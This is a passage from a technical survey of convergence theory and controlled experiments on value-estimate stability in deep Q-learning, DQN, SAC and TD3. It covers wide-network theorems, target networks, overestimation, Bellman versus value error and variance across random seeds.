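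A coverage condition replaces the sup-norm bound η in the recursion for inexact backups. Regression controls the average error over the data, and φ limits how much a policy can magnify that error by visiting state-action pairs that are rare in the data. For each number of steps m, the analysis compares the density of the pairs that policies can reach in m steps with the density of the data. If a policy can end up entirely in a region that holds one ten-thousandth of the data, the root-mean-square ratio of the densities is 100.

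φ is a discounted sum of these ratios, and it can be infinite in ordinary control problems. Suppose the data are spread evenly and some action halves the distance to a target position. Always taking that action doubles the density near the target at every step, so the ratio grows at least as 2^(m/2). Discounting keeps the sum finite only if γ is below about 0.71.

*On the Global Convergence of Fitted Q-Iteration with Two-layer Neural Network Parametrization* (2022) analyses two-layer ReLU networks without assuming that each regression is solved. It fits the network in each round by convex optimisation, whereas DQN takes gradient steps. Its error bound shrinks as the number of rounds, optimisation iterations and samples grows.

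Both theorems describe the quality of values or policies, not the parameters. With a fixed n, the network fits new noise in each round, so its parameters may keep changing forever while its policy stays within the bound.

### Why a very wide network behaves like a linear model

A separate group of theorems covers gradient steps, at the price of extremely wide networks. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima*, study a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units,

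Q(x) = (1/√m) Σ b_r max(0, w_r · x).

Here x is a unit vector that encodes the state and action. Each b_r is set to +1 or −1 at random and then stays fixed, so training changes only the vectors w_r. If a step takes the weights outside a ball of radius B around their starting point, the algorithm moves them back inside.

The output is linear in the weights as long as no unit switches between active and inactive. The weights move by at most B in total, so a typical unit moves by at most about B/√m. Initially, w_r · x has a typical size of 1/√d for inputs with d coordinates, regardless of width. With d = 16 and B = 1, this size is 0.25 and a unit in a network of width 10,000 moves by about 0.01, so at most about 3% of the units switch for a given input. With a width of 256, a common choice for SAC and TD3, up to 20% switch.

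A unit that switches has an output no larger than the distance its weights have moved. The squared difference between the network and its linear version is therefore at most B² times the share of units that switch, which is of order B³/√m, the bound that Cai and colleagues prove. As the width grows, training approaches linear TD with the network's initial gradients as features. The diverging spiral has only one parameter, and its gradient changes direction as the values move, so no similar linear approximation holds there.

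### Evaluating a policy with a wide network

For on-policy evaluation, the linear theory then supplies the rest. ΠT^π is a contraction in the norm weighted by how often the policy visits each pair, where Π now projects onto the linearised networks in the ball. Cai and colleagues prove that after T_steps sampled updates, the expected squared distance from the fixed point is at most

16(B² + σ²)/((1 − γ)² √T_steps) + (terms that shrink with width),

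where σ² bounds the variance of the sampled updates. The result holds for the average of the weights over training, not for the final weights. The main theorem assumes independent samples from the policy's long-run distribution, and an appendix extends it to dependent ones.

These rates are slow. One of the width terms falls as m^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many units. At γ = 0.99 with B = 1, the first term drops to 1 only after about 26 billion updates, even without the variance. Two linearised networks in that ball differ by at most 2 at any input, so the bound gives little information before then.

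The fixed point differs from the true values by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest achievable error. If the linearised class contains Q^π, the network converges to Q^π as the width and the number of updates grow.

This theorem bounds an average squared error over data from a fixed policy, not the largest error over all actions, so it does not guarantee the accurate critic that Zorba and Valko assume for SAC.

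### What the condition on the policy demands

For Q-learning, the maximum over actions breaks the weighted-norm argument, as it does for linear approximators. Cai and colleagues restore it with an assumption about the policy that gathers the data. For some ν > 0 and any two linearised networks Q₁ and Q₂ in the ball,

E[(Q₁(s,a) − Q₂(s,a))²] ≥ (γ + ν)² E[(max Q₁(s,·) − max Q₂(s,·))²],

with s and a drawn from the data. Since the next state has the same long-run distribution as the current one, T then shrinks weighted distances by a factor of γ/(γ + ν) or better.

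If Q₁ and Q₂ differ only at one pair (s,a), and a is the best action in s under both, then their maxima in s differ by the same amount. The inequality therefore requires the data policy to choose a in state s with probability above γ², which is about 98% at γ = 0.99.

In a problem with finitely many state-action pairs, a sufficiently wide network can change the value of one pair without affecting the others, because its gradients at different pairs are linearly independent. If the weights in the ball can make either of two actions the best one in some state, the condition would require each to have a probability above 98%, which is impossible. The condition can therefore hold at this discount only if the greedy policy stays the same throughout the ball and the actions in the data already match it almost all the time. Widening the network makes the linear approximation more accurate but the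 condition harder to satisfy. The argument does not apply to narrower function classes, because their values at different pairs move together.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong and say they know of no weaker one in the literature, even for linear Q-learning.

Xu and Gu (2019), in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Learning with Neural Network Function Approximation*, extend the Q-learning result to deep ReLU networks and to a single stream of experience from a fixed policy. They impose a similar condition on the network's initial gradients, requiring the average outer product of the gradients for actions in the data to exceed γ² times the same average for greedy actions. They defend this condition by citing earlier researchers who checked it numerically in simulations of linear Q-learning.

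The bound on the squared distance to Q*, averaged over all iterations, has three terms. The first falls roughly as 1/√T_steps. The second falls roughly as m^(−1/6), where m is the network's width, so halving it takes 64 times as many units. The third is the squared error of the best linearised fit to Q*, multiplied by 3/(1 − γ)², which is 30,000 at γ = 0.99.

Xu and Gu's comparison of the fixed point with Q* is open to objection because it assumes that ΠT shrinks the gap at every state-action pair by a factor of γ. T is only guaranteed to shrink the largest gap by this factor, and projection can increase that gap. If the linearised class contains Q*, the conclusion still holds, because Q* is then a fixed point of ΠT and the policy condition allows only one. Otherwise, the 30,000-fold term needs a different proof.

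### Faster rates and a hidden constant

In *An Improved Finite-time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, Ke, Wen and Zhang (2024) reduce the number of samples needed for a squared error of ε from about 1/ε² to about 1/ε. Their bound holds for the final weights instead of an average. They also lower the required width to the order of 1/ε², compared with the 1/ε⁴ they list for Cai and colleagues and the 1/ε⁶ they list for Xu and Gu. The activation must be smooth, like ELU or GELU, which rules out ReLU.

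The improvement comes from ignoring directions in which moving the weights doesn't change the linearised values. A wide network has many such directions, and earlier proofs included all of them when measuring the distance to one particular solution. Ke and colleagues instead compare the weights at each step with the solution that matches those weights in the irrelevant directions. For the remaining directions, they assume that every nonzero eigenvalue of the average outer product of the initial gradients is at least some constant λ₀, whatever the width.

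The bound contains 1/(λ₀² T_steps), so a small λ₀ can cancel the gain. With N pairs and linearly independent gradients, there are N nonzero eigenvalues, and they sum to the average squared length of a gradient. If that average is 1, the smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, is at most 1/N. For a million pairs, 1/λ₀² is then at least 10¹². The bound also has a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², so at γ = 0.99 the term needs at least 10¹⁶ updates to fall to 1, ignoring constants.

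Ke and colleagues justify the assumption for finite MDPs. With a continuous state space, the eigenvalues typically approach zero as the width grows, and no such constant exists. In their experiments on standard control tasks, they divided continuous states into a grid, and the wider networks converged faster to smaller errors. The theorem for Q-learning has the same 1/ε rate but again needs an additional condition on the data policy.

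### Infinite width in closed form

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, take the network's width to infinity and derive a formula for the values during training. Their setting is closer to DQN because the minibatches change over time and the targets stay frozen between refreshes. They assume deterministic transitions.

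Let X be the current minibatch, y its frozen targets and Q₀ the values when training on it begins. After a training time t, the value of any pair x is

Q_t(x) = Q₀(x) + K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−tK(X,X))) (y − Q₀(X)).

K(X,X) is the kernel between pairs in the batch, and it stays constant at infinite width. As t grows, the exponential vanishes and the network fits the batch exactly. K(x,X) determines how fitting the batch changes the values of all other pairs. The same formula applies to each new batch, starting from the values left by the previous one.

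The formula also implies that an infinitely wide ReLU network is far from meeting the sup-norm condition of Achiam and colleagues. At γ = 0.99, the condition limits the combined cross-influence of all other pairs to 0.5% of self-influence. With one hidden layer, the cross-influence between two input vectors is 16% of self-influence if they are at a right angle and 97% if their cosine is 0.99. With two hidden layers, the value at a right angle rises to 23%. An explanation of why wide networks converge must therefore use a different norm or property.

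The loss on each batch is smooth and strongly convex, so regression on that batch converges with suitable step sizes. St-Arnaud and colleagues do not prove that repeated target updates reach Q* or that the values stay bounded. If the learner fits one fixed data set exactly each time, starting from zero, the condition for over-parameterised linear models applies, with K(x′,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ as the coefficients for a next state-action pair x′.

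For the full loop they rely on an experiment in a small deterministic grid world where an agent must find a key and open a door. They held the replay memory fixed for a number of minibatch steps and then added new data. The training loss jumped after each addition and quickly returned to nearly zero, which shows that the values keep up with their targets but not that the targets are correct.

### Theorems about DQN and its target network

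Some researchers have analysed more of the actual algorithm at ordinary widths. The 2023 paper *On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks* covers the target network, replay and ε-greedy exploration with a decaying ε, assuming that some weights reproduce Q* exactly. It proves that the error falls geometrically from one target refresh to the next, down to the level that the samples allow. A larger ε widens the region of starting weights from which DQN converges, but slows convergence. The guarantee is local, so it may not cover a randomly initialised network, which may start outside that region.

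Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, study the evaluation of a fixed policy with off-policy data and a nonlinear approximator. They examine the Jacobian of the average update, the matrix that describes how the update responds to small changes in the weights θ. Without a target network, changing θ changes both the estimate and its target, and the combined Jacobian can push the weights away from a solution. Freezing the target separates the two effects. They show that the weights converge under regularity conditions and with a well-chosen refresh interval. Those conditions must exclude the two-state problem with features 1 and 2, where no refresh interval prevents divergence at γ = 0.99.

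In *Deep Q-Learning: Theoretical Insights from an Asymptotic Analysis*, Ramaswamy and Hüllermeier (2020) treat DQN as a dynamical system and characterise its long-run behaviour. They allow the environment to have several stationary distributions, so the long-run data can differ between runs. They use the result to help explain why a trained agent's performance can remain inconsistent. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the weights end up near a solution that represents Q*.

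Like the wide-network theorems for Q-learning, these results cover only methods that maximise over a finite set of actions or evaluate a fixed policy. They do not cover SAC and TD3, which train an actor network at the same time as their critics.

### Theorems about representation only

Other theorems do not analyse training. *Deep Q-Learning on Hölder Spaces* gives an approximation bound, which it distinguishes from a convergence guarantee and which is only one part of a convergence proof. In the theorem of Fan and colleagues, a bound of this kind controls the part of the statistical error that comes from the network class, while noise, data coverage and optimisation need separate arguments.

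| Theorem | Algorithm analysed | Key assumptions | What converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achiam and colleagues | Average Q-learning update, no target network | Cross-influence below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) of self-influence; small steps | Values to Q* for linear approximators; a first-order guide for networks |
| Fan and colleagues | Fitted Q-iteration, sparse ReLU networks | Independent samples; solved regressions; coverage; smooth targets | Greedy policy's average loss, down to a statistical error |
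| Cai and colleagues, neural TD | Projected TD, very wide network | On-policy data; finite actions | Values of the averaged network, to the best linearised solution |
| Cai and colleagues, neural Q-learning | Projected Q-learning, very wide network | As above, with data from a nearly greedy policy | As above |
| Xu and Gu | Projected Q-learning, very wide deep ReLU network | One stream from a fixed, nearly greedy policy | Values, averaged over iterations, to a neighbourhood of Q* |
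| Ke and colleagues | Projected TD, very wide deep network | Smooth activation; eigenvalues bounded away from zero | Values of the final network, to a neighbourhood of Q^π |
| St-Arnaud and colleagues | Frozen-target Q-learning at infinite width | Deterministic transitions; continuous-time training | Each regression; nothing proved for the outer loop |
| *On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks* | DQN with ε-greedy exploration | Network can represent Q*; suitable starting weights | Weights, up to a sampling error |
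| Fellows and colleagues | TD with a target network | Fixed policy; regularity conditions; tuned refresh interval | Weights |
| Ramaswamy and Hüllermeier | DQN | Regularity conditions | Long-run behaviour of the weights, with no bound on the distance to Q* |
| *Deep Q-Learning on Hölder Spaces* | None; approximation of exact Bellman iterates | Smooth problem | Approximation error only |

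## Controlled experiments on stability

The counterexamples prove that training can diverge, and most theorems about neural networks assume conditions that ordinary training runs don't meet. To find out how often value estimates diverge in practice and which component is responsible, researchers have trained many versions of one algorithm that differ in a single component and tracked the estimates.

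### DQN variants on Atari

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018), van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value can exceed 100 in absolute value. They used "soft divergence" to describe estimates beyond that bound. This test detects only impossible values, so it would miss an estimate of 60 for a state whose true value is 5.

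They varied the number of steps of real reward before the bootstrapped estimate (1, 3 or 10), the size of the network (four sizes) and the replay scheme. Prioritised replay samples transitions with large errors more often, which makes the data more off-policy. They tried uniform sampling and three strengths of prioritisation, each with and without a correction for the uneven sampling. They also compared four ways of computing the value of the next state:

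| Target | Network that picks the next action | Network that values it | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Online | Online | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | Target | Online | 33% |
| Target Q-learning, as in DQN | Target | Target | Below 33% |
| Double Q-learning | Online | Target | About 10% |

This makes 336 settings. With three runs of each per game, the study covers 57,456 runs of about 20 million frames.

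If the two networks have the same weights, all four targets are identical. With one-step returns, they all approximate the same backup T, which has a contraction factor of 0.99. The contraction property therefore can't explain why plain Q-learning soft-diverged about six times as often as double Q-learning. The rates average over the whole grid, including settings that few people would use, so 61% isn't the failure rate of a typical run.

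Longer returns reduced soft divergence the most. Plain Q-learning soft-diverged in 94% of runs with one-step returns and in 21% with ten-step returns. Stronger prioritisation raised the rate from 52% to 77% for plain Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. Plain Q-learning also soft-diverged more often with larger networks, in 67% of runs compared with 53% for small ones, although van Hasselt and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The rate for double Q-learning stayed near 10% at every network size.

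No run overflowed, though estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. The lack of overflow is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the runs used the Adam optimiser with a step size of 0.0001. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so it rarely moves a weight by much more than the step size, however large the error. Over a run's 1.2 million or so updates, a weight can move by roughly 120 in total. That can make the values of a four-layer network enormous, but they can't keep growing exponentially as in the linear counterexamples, where each update is proportional to the error.

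Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall by adding a second weight u to the two-state counterexample, which diverges permanently without it. The states then have values θ(1 + u) and θ(2 + u). With γ = 0.99, both states weighted equally, small steps and a start at θ = 1 and u = 0, the value of state 2 climbs to about 2,300. By then u is about 47 and the two features differ by only 2%, so updates at state 2 shrink the values more than updates at state 1 increase them. Both values then fall to 0, the correct answer.

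Settings with soft divergence tended to score worse, but the correlation may not be causal. One-step returns, for instance, could inflate the values and separately slow learning. Some Q-learning runs had estimates around 1,000 and still played reasonably well, probably because the estimates still ranked the actions roughly correctly. The setting with the best median score used plain Q-learning targets without a target network, along with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay.

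### Restoring one error at a time

Nobody can compute the exact backup on Atari, so the different sources of error are mixed together. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, separated them on eight small tasks where they could compute Q* and TQ exactly, including grid worlds, a discretised pendulum and a random graph with 256 states. They first applied the exact backup to every state-action pair and fitted a two-layer ReLU network to the result, which is the loop Q_{k+1} = ΠTQ_k. They then added sampling noise, followed by a replay buffer, which brings the algorithm close to DQN.

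**Capacity.** With exact backups there is no sampling noise, so any gap between the loop's solution and the best fit to Q* comes from bootstrapping. The gap was large for small networks and much smaller for large ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that the network must represent every intermediate function as well as the solution. Values grew beyond ten times Q* in only 0.9% of their experiments. That figure isn't comparable with the Atari rates, which use a different threshold and come from runs that never solve a regression.

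To study overfitting, Fu and colleagues took a fixed sequence of value functions from one run and refitted each with different amounts of data. More samples gave lower errors on the current policy's states, and a replay buffer gave the lowest errors, even though it contained old data. With too many gradient steps per sample, learning started fast and then got worse. TD3 showed the same pattern on two simulated robots with a small replay buffer. Stopping each regression at the best moment gave a modest gain, but this required the true returns or Bellman errors, which a real learner doesn't have.

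**Moving targets.** They slowed the target by replacing TQ with αTQ + (1 − α)Q, which contracts by a factor of 1 − α + αγ. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 the factor is 0.999, so the exact iteration needs ten times as many backups. In most cases the undamped backup (α = 1) learned fastest and ended with the highest return. Only networks with 4 or 16 units per layer did slightly better with a slow target. This experiment doesn't test what happens without a target network, since even at α = 1 the target stays frozen until the regression finishes.

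Data shift, measured as how much the weighting μ changed between rounds, had little correlation with returns. Prioritised weighting changed the most and still performed well.

The choice of weighting mattered more. With exact backups, broad weightings that cover many state-action pairs gave the best returns, and Fu and colleagues concluded that coverage matters more than staying on-policy. Their results for the version with a replay buffer are less clear. The table gives the average return as a fraction of an expert's:

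| Weighting or sampling | 16 units per layer | 64 units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Uniform over all pairs | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Current policy's own distribution | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Optimal policy's distribution | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Prioritised replay | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Adversarial sampling | 0.43 | 0.51 |

Adversarial sampling, Fu and colleagues' own method, uses a second network to find transitions with large errors. Here uniform weighting barely helped, while using the current policy's distribution more than doubled the small network's return. Each entry has five seeds, so a difference like 0.49 versus 0.51 means little.

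The two studies found opposite effects of network size. Larger networks made plain Q-learning less stable on Atari but made learning more stable in the small tasks. Differences in design could explain this. Fu and colleagues froze the target and solved each regression, often with every state-action pair in the data. The unstable Atari runs took single gradient steps towards a target that moved with the network, using whatever data the agent had collected. We can't infer from either result how a larger critic behaves in SAC or TD3, although Fu and colleagues also found that larger networks helped SAC on three robot tasks, with three seeds each.

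### Comparing estimates with actual returns

An estimate can be badly wrong without exceeding 100. A stricter check is to run the policy and compare its return with the value the network predicted.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) compared DQN's value estimates with actual returns on 49 Atari games. The estimate was the network's highest action value, averaged over 125,000 evaluation steps, and the return was the discounted return of the best policy from the run. DQN overestimated in all 49 games. On Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates grew so much that they are plotted on a logarithmic scale, and scores fell as the growth began.

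The upward bias of a maximum over noisy estimates grows with the number of actions. If all actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest of m estimates exceeds the true value by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. That is 0.33 for two actions and 0.89 for the 18 actions of the full Atari controller. Bootstrapping then carries this error into the value estimates for earlier states.

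Double DQN changes only the target: the online network picks the next action and the target network estimates its value. Its estimates were much closer to the true returns than DQN's. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, though Double DQN scored lower than DQN on 18 of the 49 games. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver argued that overestimation had caused the instability, since Double DQN is just as off-policy and learned far more steadily. The 2018 grid partly supports this argument. Inverse double Q-learning, which reduces overestimation but bootstraps from the network in training, cut soft divergence from 61% to 33%. The remaining gap between it and double Q-learning comes from bootstrapping from a separate network.

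Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimated action values in 56 of 57 games, because its target network is a delayed copy of the online network and shares its errors. Training two value functions to evaluate each other's action choices reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved the score in 47.

Less overestimation didn't always lead to better play. The main version, in which the two functions share all hidden layers, beat Double DQN's average score by 31%. A version with two fully separate networks overestimated less, and often underestimated, but beat Double DQN's average score by only 23%. Giving each separate network its own replay buffer lowered the estimates further and substantially hurt the scores. Doubling the number of gradient updates also reduced performance, even though overestimation stayed below Double DQN's.

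Fujimoto and colleagues ran the same kind of check on actor-critic methods, using two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker2d. They averaged the critic's estimate over 10,000 states and compared it with the average return of 1,000 episodes that followed the current policy from states in the replay buffer. DDPG, the single-critic method that TD3 improves on, clearly overestimated returns. Using Double DQN's target hardly helped, because the actor changes so slowly that the current and target networks nearly agree. Training two independent actor-critic pairs helped more but didn't remove the bias. Taking the minimum of two critics reduced it greatly.

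They also removed each component of TD3 in turn and measured the average return over ten runs:

| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the minimum of two critics | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Without delayed actor updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Without target smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |

Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates accounts for most of the return on Ant and none of it on HalfCheetah. It may do more than reduce overestimation. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that the minimum of two noisy estimates is lower where the noise is larger, so it also steers the actor towards states where the critics agree. The scores don't show how much each effect contributes.

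### Training without a target network

Fujimoto and colleagues also tested the target network on Hopper by tracking the estimated value of a randomly chosen state. With a fixed policy, the estimates converged similarly with slow targets, fast targets and no separate target, although they were more volatile without one. When the policy kept learning from the critic, the runs with fast-changing targets diverged badly. The policy update was therefore part of the cause, at least in this task, and a theorem about evaluating a fixed policy would not cover it.

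Later researchers found replacements for the target network. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) introduced the most developed of these, the parallelised Q-network (PQN). PQN runs many copies of a task at once, trains on the fresh data and then discards it, so it needs no large replay memory either. Its targets combine returns of several lengths, weighted using a parameter λ. It also uses layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which shifts and rescales a layer's activations separately for each input so that their average is 0 and their overall size is fixed.

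A theorem motivates the design. Let f and f′ be the last hidden layer's outputs for the current and next state-action pairs, and let v be a unit vector in any direction the final weights can move. The update pushes the weights away from a solution along v if γ(v·f)(v·f′) − (v·f)² is positive on average. This quantity is at most (γ²/4)(v·f′)². Without normalisation, f′ can be large for pairs that are rare in the data, as in the two-state example. LayerNorm keeps the length of f′ at or below 1, so the push is at most γ²/4, or 0.245 at γ = 0.99, whatever the data distribution. A larger penalty on the final weights makes the total negative. The remaining terms come from the network's nonlinearity and shrink as the network gets wider.

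Gallici and colleagues prove that a wide enough network with this penalty converges, but the penalty can make value estimates far too low. For example, if a single state leads back to itself with a reward of 1, and its value is estimated using one weight with a feature of 1, the estimate settles at 1/(1 − γ + c), where c is the penalty. With γ = 0.99 and c just above 0.245, the estimate is about 3.9, while the true value is 100.

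The PQN experiments needed the penalty only on Baird's star, and even there most of the stabilising effect came from LayerNorm. In all the other environments, LayerNorm alone kept training stable, so the theorem, which assumes the penalty, does not cover those runs. The theorem also applies to evaluating a fixed policy on data from a fixed distribution, whereas PQN maximises over actions and changes its own data as it learns. A table in the paper nevertheless lists PQN as convergent and DQN as not.

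PQN reached human-level scores in 40 of 57 Atari games. With 100 million extra frames, it matched the median score of Rainbow, a 2018 combination of DQN improvements, and trained about 50 times faster. It also did well on a large open-ended survival game and several cooperative multi-agent games. These scores show that the policies kept improving without a target network, but not that the value estimates were accurate.

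Removing single components on a set of ten Atari games showed which ones mattered:

- LayerNorm improved the scores significantly. Batch normalisation, which rescales using averages over the minibatch, could make them worse when applied throughout the network.
- The best λ was 0.65, far ahead of one-step targets. For exact backups of a fixed policy, this λ lowers the contraction factor from 0.99 to 0.97 at γ = 0.99.
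- Adding a replay buffer of a million transitions gave the same final score but took about six times as long.

PQN thus replaces the target network with several changes at once, two of which reduce bootstrapping and the age of the data. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) also attributes its stability to parallel environments together with normalisation. Such changes don't always transfer between methods. CrossQ, an earlier method without a target network, relies on batch normalisation plus several further modifications, and adding those modifications to PQN lowered its scores.

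Nagarajan and colleagues kept target networks, and found that fixed targets and long intervals between copies helped. In *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026) note that many algorithms still depend on target networks, and that updating the target more slowly makes it steadier but more out of date. Their method emphasises transitions on which the target and online networks agree. It raised the median peak score on ten Atari games by 38% and took less than 4% more time.

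The older studies therefore need some updating. The 94% rate for one-step Q-learning in the 2018 grid came from small networks without normalisation, so it doesn't imply that a normalised network must fail without a target copy.

### Where the experiments and the theorems disagree

An experiment that changes one component and keeps the rest fixed can identify a cause of instability in the tasks and networks tested. It can't guarantee stability on a new task, and a component that matters in one network may not matter in another, as the results on network size and batch normalisation show. A theorem holds for every problem that meets its conditions, but it may not cover the problem at hand. Most apparent conflicts between theorems and experiments come from this difference.

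An appendix of *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* wrongly argues that values can't diverge without bound if every state-action pair has a positive weight and the approximator is linear. The two-state problem with equal weights is a counterexample, since its values grow without limit for every γ above 5/6. The argument relies on the bound η/(1 − γ) for inexact backups, which requires a single limit η on the error of every regression. In the two-state problem, the largest regression error at γ = 0.99 is 0.79θ, so it grows with the values and no such limit exists.

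The sup-norm condition of Achiam and colleagues is conservative. Ordinary networks don't satisfy it, yet most Atari runs with a separate target network never soft-diverged. This doesn't contradict the condition, but it makes the condition a poor predictor of which runs will fail.

The theorems for very wide networks do not predict the effect of size on Atari either. For Q-learning, they assume that the data come from a nearly greedy policy. The agents in the grid took random actions only 1% of the time, but their replay memories held up to a million transitions from older policies, whose preferred actions may have differed. This assumption was therefore probably false for many of the runs.

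The results on target networks seem to conflict most sharply. In the two-state problem, no copying interval prevents divergence at γ = 0.99, and Gopalan and Thoppe's analysis of linear DQN implies that the refresh rate can't change the set of possible limits. Yet on Atari, bootstrapping from a separate network was among the strongest stabilisers, and on Lunar Lander the copying interval determined whether some runs learned at all. These experiments used step sizes that were constant or restarted with every copy, so Gopalan and Thoppe's analysis, which applies in the limit of ever smaller steps, doesn't describe them. They also measured whether values stayed reasonable and scores improved during a finite run, which a target network can affect even if it doesn't affect the eventual limit. Lee's convergence theorem for target networks uses a constant step size, so it is closer to the experiments,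 but it covers only linear approximators.

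## What full training runs show

In a full training run, researchers train a complete algorithm on a task and report how well the agent performs. Runs from different papers differ in network, optimiser, data and tuning at the same time, so comparing them gives observational rather than experimental evidence. A good score shows that one combination worked, but not why it worked or whether any part of the training loop converged.

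### What a learning curve records

A learning curve plots an agent's average return or success rate against the number of training steps. At regular intervals, researchers run the current policy for some episodes and average the results, then average again over several random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the random choices during training. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained policies for simulated robots for 5 million gradient steps. They tested each policy every 250,000 steps, with 15 attempts at each of five goals, and usually used four seeds. If a policy succeeds half the time, its measured success rate over 75 attempts has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so the curve for a single seed moves up and down even when the policy doesn't change.

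A flat curve shows that the average return has stopped changing. Some seeds may still be improving while others get worse, and a policy can change without changing its return. Value estimates can drift while the policy stays the same, as long as they still rank the actions the same way. Some of van Hasselt and colleagues' Atari agents, for instance, played reasonably well with impossibly high estimates. The plot also doesn't show the weights. To check whether the values have settled, researchers can save the network at several points in training and compare its outputs on a fixed set of states, though settled values may still be wrong.

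The result also depends on when training stops. Park and colleagues compared two versions of SAC on a puzzle in which a robot arm presses buttons. One version used one-step targets and the other used 25 steps of real reward. After 1 million gradient steps, the success rate was 19% for the one-step version and 20% for the 25-step version. When training ended at 5 million steps, the rates were 16% and 71%.

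### Bellman error and value error

The training loss isn't a reliable sign of accurate values either. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* shows this with a frozen policy from a fully trained TD3 agent. The policy's return is constant, yet the critics that learn to evaluate it range from accurate to badly wrong.

The researchers collected data with the frozen policy itself and with noisier versions of it. At noise level 0.5, the agent took a uniformly random action half the time and otherwise added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. They then trained critics in two ways. Fitted Q-evaluation regresses on a frozen target, as DQN does, but for a fixed policy. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts the estimate and its target together to shrink the difference between them. The simulated robots are deterministic, so the researchers could compute the Bellman error exactly. Value error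 is the average absolute gap between the estimate and the true value, divided by the average true value. On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, the results were:

| Data | Residual minimisation: squared Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: squared Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
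| Noise 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| Noise 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

Residual minimisation's Bellman error fell 16-fold from the first row to the last, while its value error grew tenfold. On the noisiest data, fitted Q-evaluation had a Bellman error almost 7,000 times larger than residual minimisation's, but its values were about six times more accurate.

Missing data can cause this. Suppose state X leads to state Y, no state gives any reward, and the data contain the transition from X but none from Y. If the critic values X at 99 and Y at 100, then with γ = 0.99 the target for X is also 99. The Bellman error on the data is zero, although both true values are 0. Residual minimisation can reach such solutions by changing the value of Y to fit X. Fitted Q-evaluation holds the value of Y fixed during each regression, so it can't reduce its loss in this way.

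Bellman error and value error were strongly correlated when the data was on-policy and the training method was held fixed, so Bellman error can still be a useful objective in that setting. It is a poor way to compare different methods or to judge critics trained on off-policy data, such as those in DQN, SAC and TD3. The frozen-target loss that fitted Q-evaluation minimises was no better a predictor of value error.

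### Spread across random seeds

Henderson and colleagues drew attention to the effect of random seeds in 2018. Rawat recounts that they trained leading algorithms on six simulated-robot tasks, changed only the seed, and got learning curves that didn't overlap. Rawat lists TD3 and SAC among those algorithms, probably by mistake, since the experiments predate both.

Rawat also describes a 2021 analysis by Agarwal and colleagues of Atari 100k, a benchmark that limits the agent to 100,000 steps of play. Comparing average scores from five runs per game made a useless change look beneficial about half the time. This is expected if uncertainty is ignored, because the newer of two equally good algorithms has the higher average in half of all comparisons. When Agarwal and colleagues accounted for uncertainty, several widely cited improvements disappeared or reversed.

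Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. This makes comparisons less sensitive to outliers, but it can hide instability. If six of eight runs score 100 and two collapse to 0, the ordinary mean is 75 and the interquartile mean is 100.

Variation between random seeds is still a problem. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports 20 seeds on each of eight tasks, with 500 million steps per run. With three seeds, the 95% confidence bands overlapped for most of training, and the ranking of methods was unclear. Averaged over tasks, the confidence interval narrowed from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks it was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 gave different ones.

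Claims about stability need even more seeds than claims about averages, because they concern rare failures. If one run in ten collapses, an experiment with three seeds will have no collapses 73% of the time, one with ten seeds 35% of the time, and one with twenty seeds 12% of the time.

Methods that don't bootstrap can also be unstable. Park and colleagues also tested contrastive RL, which learns values without bootstrapping, on a task where a humanoid robot walks through a maze. With 100 million transitions, its success rate averaged 76% with a standard deviation of 39 points. Three runs near 95% and one below 20% would produce these figures. SAC with multi-step targets averaged 91% on the same data, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

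### Value blow-up on fixed datasets

Offline RL learns from a fixed dataset without interacting with the environment. Critics can overestimate the value of actions that the data don't contain, and the learner never gets the experience that would correct these errors.

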